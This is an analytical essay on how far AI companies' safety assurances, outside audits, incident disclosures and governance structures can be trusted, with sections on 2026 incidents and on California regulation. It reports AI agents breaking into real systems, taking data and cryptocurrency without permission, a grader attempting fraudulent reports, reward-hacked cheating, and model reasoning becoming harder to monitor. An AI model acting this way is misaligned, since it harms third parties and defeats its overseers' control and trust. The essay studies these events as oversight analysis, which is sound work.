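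Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that one of its models has a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything it does. If a model did, Anthropic claims only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its low estimate of the risk therefore rests mainly on its view that such a model is unlikely to exist, and much less on its ability to contain one. Anthropic's report also lists ways in which the company could be wrong. Its models might hide their abilities better or recognise tests more often than it believes, and dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow.

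A low risk from today's models is consistent with the executives' warnings about future ones. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%, was one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 report. The report covered the models Anthropic had that summer, while his estimate covered whatever the industry builds over ten years. But a member of the public who hears "very low" from the company and 10% from one of its staff will probably not realize that the two assessments cover different models.

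OpenAI's staff have also spoken openly about the limits of their safety work. In September 2026 Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed" (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month earlier Sam Altman had told a journalist quoted by Mowshowitz that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had paused training its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold.

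The charge that developers simply assure the public of safety is therefore too broad, at least for these two companies. It is still fair to complain that they admit the limits mostly in long technical documents and specialist interviews, and that they keep selling the models. By mid-October, Astra was OpenAI's flagship product.

### How far an assurance should change anyone's mind

A company's assurance that its safeguards are adequate is informative if the company would have been much less likely to give it had it been false. Suppose that 100 developers have adequate safeguards and 100 do not. Of those with adequate safeguards, 99 say that their safeguards are adequate. Of those without, 90 say the same, because they are mistaken or want the sales. The public then hears 189 assurances, of which 99 are true. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a company's safeguards were adequate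 should raise that to about 52% after hearing its assurance.

Now suppose that an outside auditor passes 90 of the 100 developers with adequate safeguards and 20 of the 100 without them. Of the 110 that pass, 90 have adequate safeguards, so a pass raises the chance that a developer's safeguards are adequate from 50% to about 82%.

| What an outsider learns | Adequate developers, out of 100 | Inadequate developers, out of 100 | Chance that the safeguards are adequate |
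|---|---|---|---|
| The company calls its safeguards adequate | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| The company does not | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| The company passes the audit | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| The company fails the audit | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| The company passes a more lenient audit | 90 | 60 | 60% |

The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that an audit is valuable because it fails bad systems. The lenient auditor in the last row passes just as many good systems, but its approval is little better as evidence of safety than the company's own word.

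An admission that safeguards are inadequate deserves more weight than an assurance that they are adequate, because a company with good safeguards has almost no reason to call them inadequate. If a company declines to vouch for its safeguards, they are probably inadequate. Chen's remark about the industry is therefore better evidence than favourable scores would have been.

A penalty for lying would make assurances more informative, because fewer companies with bad safeguards would claim to have good ones. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also doesn't penalize honest mistakes if the company had reasonable grounds for its statement.

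### What a clean test result can establish

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no serious failures. If each use of the model has the same small chance p of failing, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. The developer can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At that rate, the model would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses.

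The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test is too small to tell. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so a developer would need about three billion such tests to show that its model fails less than once in a billion uses.

All this assumes that the tests resemble real use, but failure rates can differ enormously between settings. In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access and initially found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If each incident took up one record, the rate was about 1 in 47,000.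 At that rate, a run of 10,000 such tests would have had an 81% chance of including no such incident.

The British government's AI Security Institute found a much higher rate in a different test, in which it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). In both cases the testers had switched off safeguards that Anthropic puts on the models it sells, so neither rate applies to ordinary customers. But someone who knew only the first rate, 1 in 47,000, would not have expected the second to be above 1 in 5.

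### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set up a page for disclosing other misbehaviour by its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model took hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency that did not belong to it. Both models' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was acceptable, but the models took the action anyway.

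An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

These delays are a problem even for someone who trusts OpenAI completely. The four cases it added in October were all from June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. If it had announced in July that nothing of the kind had happened, it would have been sincere but wrong. Some of the false assurances in the example of 200 developers come from companies in this position.

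OpenAI knew about one episode that it kept from the public. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that hardly anyone had edited for a decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the company said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

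Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published disclosure timelines. According to Fried and Sabin, it will disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that involve third parties will take longer. A breach of somebody else's system would normally be one of these, so the public may wait longest to learn about the cases that affect it most.

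The rules are also voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not have covered these events. California's law, for example, requires developers to report mainly incidents that injure or kill people or reveal a greater risk of catastrophe.

#### How the companies explain them

OpenAI blames security controls that were too weak to catch the behaviour and models that improved faster than it expected. It has since stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and testing, and it monitors much more of their activity during both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the company's own incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which rationalised actions they were inclined to take and would do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic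 had openly described both faults in earlier system cards, but had not acted on them well enough to keep the models away from other people's computers.

Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that OpenAI's training was partly at fault. If an automated grader misses a model's cheating, it rewards the model for succeeding, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. In OpenAI's most recent case, from 6 October, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports on what it had found.

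Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have a simpler explanation: basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents. Of the explanations, this one most suggests that developers gave safety too little weight. Keeping a model that was still in testing off the internet required no scientific breakthrough, and OpenAI did it within months once the public was watching. But the need for such controls is easier to see afterwards, and a model that cannot use the internet is harder to train for work that requires it.

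Many of these incidents happened during training or testing, when the safeguards that customers get were switched off, so they are weak evidence that the products on sale are unsafe. They are much stronger evidence against the idea that developers can be relied on to control a model and know what it is doing before they release it.

#### What disclosure counts for

Disclosing incidents is evidence of a company's candour, but it makes the company look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. The evaluator METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company could have fewer incidents on such a list because it behaved better, investigated less or disclosed less. Wider counts are also an unreliable measure of safety. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure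 to build safeguards*, cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but more people were also using AI and reporting on it.

Some disclosures were clearly voluntary. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing things in August that it did not have to, though much of what it revealed alarms him, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It began publishing cases only after the attack on Hugging Face, and it admitted the wiki episode the day after outsiders described it. Still, most of the 19 cases on its page would probably have stayed unknown if it had said nothing.

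### Outside evaluators

An evaluator's assessment is more reliable than the company's word if the evaluator can see enough to find problems and is willing to report them. METR has shown that it will disagree in public. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion, though it did not find that the risk was high. When Anthropic addressed the risk again in August, METR agreed that it was low but thought that the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

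Anthropic has gradually given up some control over outside reviews of its risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would get access like an employee's and would publish its findings. According to Akinai (2026), on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, six people from METR received this access, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

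Anthropic can still redact evidence from outside assessments of its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, but such information is also commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more. Readers of the assessment now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement if METR is independent, because it has no model to sell.

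SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the standards that apply to accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

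Donations fund METR, although developers have also given it access to their models and credit for running them. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, so no developer could ruin it by withholding a fee. But even an evaluator who takes no money from a developer may drift towards the lenient audit in the table if she hesitates to embarrass people she knows there. A developer can also end an evaluator's access, and an evaluator that expects this to follow a harsh report may soften the report.

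Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Besides METR, it has engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's goodwill, but it has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

The complaint about staffing is less convincing, because one or two outside testers have been enough to find multiple vulnerabilities. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, where two people found a number of vulnerabilities, also in three weeks. Both companies had agreed to let the testers in. Before the tests, either company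 could have sincerely overrated its monitoring.

Preparing for an outside check can also make a company search more thoroughly. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. The company noticed these records only in August, while it was collecting material for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

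Outside checks on safety depend on the developer's consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but a company can avoid a bad result by declining to take part. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that even after the attack on Hugging Face, the only people known to have examined what happened did so with OpenAI's permission. They said no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and they want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

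When an evaluator finds a fault, someone must also be able to make the company fix it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants agreed measurement standards, a way to tell those affected when checks fail, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Without these, the audits that several developers promised in the White House Accord of September 2026 could become what she calls "a checkbox exercise".

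### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on a company's staff to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal had reported on 1 October that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

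OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company did not describe what the researchers had shared.

Korbak said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor what AI models do. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of its short-term business interests,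 according to ABC News.

Balesni's subject was awkward for OpenAI. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had found in its own evaluations of Astra that this reasoning had become substantially less revealing. But OpenAI published that finding itself, so it was evidently not trying to keep the whole problem secret.

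Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule because they sincerely believed safety required it, and managers may have enforced the rule more strictly because they disliked the result. The messages to METR and the policy in force at the time would resolve much of this, but OpenAI has published neither. Companies need to protect their secrets if they are to let outside evaluators in, and employees who casually passed those secrets on would make other companies less willing to do so.

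The effect of the dismissals on other employees does not depend much on who was right. According to the letter, communications about the dismissals have "made our former colleagues afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. The former employees who wrote it are not neutral, but the fear would be reasonable. Researchers at OpenAI now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders, but they do not know exactly what the three did wrong, so it is safer for them to tell METR less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell an evaluator.

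### Protection for whistleblowers

OpenAI has an internal route for staff who disagree about disclosure. Under rules it announced in September, any employee may report a suspected case of misalignment and, if overruled about publishing it, may appeal to senior leadership. This helps if a middle manager is hiding something, but less if the senior leaders themselves would rather not publish, and they have the most to lose when bad news lowers the company's value.

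Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, but a developer can legally take large risks with a new model. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns with their boards, regulators and suitable independent organisations without punishment.

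California's SB 53 partly meets the objection. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An agent that breaks into a health portal and does little harm would probably not qualify. The protection also covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance might not be protected. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act, but not to reports made to METR.

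## Whether company structure can hold profit in check

An employee who reports a danger internally needs someone at the company with the power to stop a release and a reason to use it. In most companies, a board of directors elected by the shareholders has that power. Google kept this arrangement, while OpenAI and Anthropic changed it so that people without a financial stake would have a say.

### What an ordinary company may do

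Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) classes as a traditional for-profit corporation. Alphabet's shareholders elect its directors, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes because some of their shares carry ten votes each.

The law allows such a company to be careful. American courts rarely second-guess directors who give up profit now for what they judge to be the company's long-term good. Alphabet could therefore hold back a dangerous model and tell angry shareholders that a disaster would have cost them more, but nobody could force it to hold the model back. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure after Google bought the laboratory in 2014, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

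### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into its charter.

In the earlier example, another month of testing costs a company $200 million in profit and avoids $500 million of expected harm. Directors of a public benefit corporation could order the test, and shareholders could not win a lawsuit against them just by proving that the test lost money. The directors could also skip the test, because Delaware courts accept any balance struck by informed directors who have no personal interest in the matter, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

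Few people can bring such a case. In Delaware only shareholders can sue over the balance, not the outsiders who would bear most of the harm, and those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Delaware's attorney general has no independent right to sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, while Nevada's does. A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, more than a year before the public found out.

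The Basis Point Insight opinion piece *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls the Delaware model "riddled with loopholes" and argues for specific goals with numbers and deadlines. A judge could decide much more easily whether a company had spent a promised sum on safety than whether it had failed to benefit humanity. Anthropic also thought the model was too weak by itself, because it allows directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it.

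### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. To raise money, it created a for-profit arm in 2019, kept it under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. A cap gives investors less reason to gamble on an enormous success, but a cap this high still leaves them plenty of reason to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that OpenAI was not open about the cap's size.

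The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public. It offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

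The directors had the legal right to do what they did, but they could not run a company that was about to lose its staff. Microsoft could influence the outcome without a vote because it could give those people jobs and chips.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board removed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The directors also gave employees very little explanation. A board that could point to a particular dangerous model might have kept the support of more employees.

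### The conversion of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's control over it. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend the money from them on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment. A coalition of critics called Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene.

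The attorneys general of Delaware and California could set conditions on OpenAI's conversion because the company had started as a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 they allowed the conversion, which removed the cap on returns, subject to conditions.

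The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
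- The Foundation must warn California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to give up control or change the company's mission, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes.

The second condition goes further than the law on public benefit corporations. Directors deciding whether to test for another month would have to ignore the $200 million. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, but says it is still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

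California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was bargaining over safety with a company that he also wanted to keep in the state. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among his achievements, and their agreement included a statement that OpenAI would generate "material local and state tax revenue".

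### Who sits on OpenAI's boards

The conditions work only if the Foundation's directors are willing to use their powers against the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent member. The other nine have to supervise decisions they may have made themselves. The company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers give them mandatory annual training on their separate duties.

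The Foundation also has a great deal of money at stake. It held 26% of the company in July 2026, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November, that stake would be worth $325 billion. A delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation $3.25 billion that it could have given to charity. Its directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests when they make safety decisions, but outsiders cannot know whether they do.

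Even a director who follows the rule may favour speed. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director who believes humanity will do best if OpenAI develops it first could release a model early with only the mission in mind. The mission's wording therefore matters. The Report Card complains that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement, although Delaware's attorney general understands the mission to include safe development.

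Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's dismissal is a partial counterexample, since the nonprofit tried to impose its authority but failed. Private lawsuits have not enforced the mission either. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman for abandoning the mission and lost (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

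### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that this majority is now four of seven directors and that the trustees can also stop company decisions. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

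The founders have a separate source of power, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A company owned by the seven founders received it when Anthropic went public. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the share was meant to help protect them from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes of shares but sells only one to the public. Even if every public shareholder demanded faster releases, the founders could outvote them.

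Anthropic's main business partners hold mostly non-voting shares, but a partner that supplies a developer's chips can put pressure on it without voting. Microsoft, for example, had no votes at OpenAI in 2023 but could still put pressure on the company.

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust's members are better suited to ordinary good governance than to AI safety. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he says the founders and employees can together overrule it. So the Trust offers the least protection against the founders. If they stopped caring about safety, the Trust could prevail only if the employees sided with it, although most of them own shares too.

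The public cannot enforce the terms of Anthropic's Trust. Under the 2023 design, the company and large groups of long-standing shareholders could sue to do so. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general can demand the kind of concessions that OpenAI made.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which gave the Trust a natural occasion to object. Under the old safety policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the trustees. The trustees may have agreed that the promise was badly designed, or they may have objected without success, but neither they nor the company has publicly described their views. There is also no publicly known case of the Trust or OpenAI's safety committee stopping a release that managers wanted. That could be because these bodies are weak, or because managers drop plans they expect to be vetoed.

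### What a comparison of the three companies shows

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, studied whether these differences in structure affect what the companies do. In her report, which the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, she compared the legal forms of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct, and drew on changes in OpenAI's form over time.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
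|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | Alphabet's shareholders | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust chooses four of seven, and the founders control the vote on the others |
| Who can sue if the company neglects its mission | Nobody, though shareholders can sue over their own losses | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, and attorneys general through the nonprofit | Shareholders with $2 million of shares |
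| What directors may do against shareholders' wishes | Give up profit now for the company's long-term good | Ignore profit completely on safety questions | Put the public's interest ahead of profit, though they need not |

Lévesque concludes that all three companies choose money over mission when the two conflict. In *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary of the report, she writes that the special structures "cannot withstand financial pressure" and that upcoming stock market listings have made this worse.

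All three companies made their safety promises depend partly on what rivals do, which supports her argument. In July 2026, outside reviewers also gave Google DeepMind, which has an ordinary company structure, the same C grade as OpenAI. But three companies are too few to isolate the effect of structure, because they also differ in their founders, staff and customers. Anthropic, for example, might have behaved worse without its Trust.

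Her claim that money always wins is too strong. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and says this cost it billions of dollars. But the refusal is weak evidence that the company's structure works, because Anthropic's managers made the decision, and managers of an ordinary company could have done the same. OpenAI's conversion is better evidence that legal form matters. Two attorneys general blocked a plan that OpenAI's leaders and investors wanted, and they could not have done so if OpenAI had always been an ordinary company.

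### Whether the need for capital decides everything

Lévesque attributes this to developers' need to keep raising money to train and run their models. Critics made a stronger version of this argument in 2024. They argued that a developer that wants to influence the most advanced AI has to keep building it, which takes computing power that only technology giants and large investors can pay for. These backers will not commit billions of dollars to a company that might refuse, for altruistic reasons, to release the result. The developer must therefore act as if it wanted only profit, or its backers will move their money and chips to one that does. On this view, an unusual company structure survives only until it interferes with profit, and it may do harm by persuading politicians that AI companies can govern themselves.

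OpenAI's crisis fits this argument well, but investors can also pay less for their shares instead of walking away. Suppose a company needs $50 billion and would be worth $1 trillion, including the new money, if investors were sure it would always put profit first. It would have to sell them 5% of its shares. If they valued it at a fifth less because its board might halt a release, it would have to sell them 6.25%. The existing owners would be left with a smaller stake, but the company would still raise the $50 billion.

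When Anthropic listed, for example, investors bought tens of billions of dollars of shares in a company where trustees choose most of the board. They may have accepted the risk that the trustees would sacrifice profit, or they may have thought it would never happen. In the second case, raising money will become more expensive for Anthropic the first time the Trust uses its power.

The main reply to the critics is that people who control a company's votes can use them as they choose. Investors cannot dismiss Dario Amodei for delaying a model. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so a higher share price would benefit them personally less than it would most executives. Many Anthropic employees joined because they were worried about AI, and a developer that lost its best researchers over safety would soon fall behind. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees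 can overturn a board's decision, although they did so to bring back a chief executive and had a financial interest because they had shares to sell.

But founders who control the votes must still meet their company's financial commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services as part of its 2025 restructuring (Fortune, 2025). Such contracts limit even a founder who cares nothing for profit. Anthropic can easily afford a delay like the six weeks it accepted in November. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because the payments would continue while customers moved to newer models elsewhere. The founders are therefore free to delay for safety for months, but probably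 not for years.

### What going public changes

Anthropic is the most valuable public benefit corporation ever to list its shares, and it will have to ask investors for patience in its first years on the market while it spends billions, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Its employees can now see every day how a delay affects their savings. Lévesque expects listings to weaken the incentive to put mission before profit, but also to give outsiders new ways to hold the companies to their commitments.

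One of these is the lower threshold for suing. Before the listing, shareholders needed 2% of Anthropic, worth $30 billion at the offer price, to challenge how its directors balanced profit against the public interest, so hardly anyone could have done so. Now a group of shareholders with $2 million in shares can. They would still have to persuade a court that no sensible person would have struck that balance.

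Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote. They cannot win against the founders' 50.1%, but a large protest vote would embarrass the company.

Securities law may be more useful to shareholders, because it penalises companies that mislead investors. If a developer exaggerated its safeguards and its shares fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue for their losses. That gives a listed company a strong reason to be accurate about safety but much less reason to be safe, since a company that discloses a danger has not misled anyone. Any damages would also go to investors, even if other people had suffered the harm.

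In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that it must balance their interests against the public's, so it can more easily defend a decision that costs them money. But a duty to balance interests is weaker than a promise to put humanity first, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) concludes that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room".

OpenAI's listing would raise a different problem. Bracy, who campaigned for California's intervention, points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board through a special class of shares. A sale would remove the Foundation's financial reason to favour growth, but investors would be unable to replace the company's directors. Bracy wants the federal stock market regulator to examine the arrangement before investors buy.

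## Whether governments that gain from AI regulate it less

Two state attorneys general made OpenAI accept limits that its leaders had not wanted, although one of them was also trying to keep the company and its tax payments in California. Critics of the industry expect governments to favor growth more often in such cases. Their hypothesis is that the more a government stands to gain from AI, the weaker or later its safety rules will be, all else being equal.

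The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody can see how California would regulate AI without its AI companies. Even a strict law there would not refute it, since the state might otherwise have passed a stricter one. Researchers can still examine what governments decided, what reasons officials gave, and whether rules are weaker where and when more money is at stake.

### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut their models down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

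Governor Gavin Newsom discussed the bill at a technology conference on 17 September. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). Business Insider reported him saying that signing the wrong bills over a few years could profoundly damage the state's competitiveness. But he also spoke of a deep sense of responsibility to address the more extreme risks (Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024)).

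Twelve days later, Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons that sounded rather different. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of their use. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. He mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, but not tax revenue.

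Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's objection that the bill left out small models, because a bill that covered them too would have met even more resistance. He thought Newsom was worried about the industry, had given in to lobbyists or was thinking of running for president. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, supports this doubt because it also covers only the largest models.

Newsom's remarks at the conference are therefore probably better evidence of his motives than his veto message. They are good evidence that the industry's economic value affected his decision, but weak evidence that tax revenue in particular did, because a governor may also want to keep AI companies for their jobs, prestige or donations.

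### SB 53 and after

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Some of the industry's biggest companies had spent millions of dollars on a last effort to stop it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

California's AI safety law counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which a state that depends on revenue from AI will not regulate it. But the law is much milder than SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened it and that an early draft would have required outside audits. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, makes a similar point.

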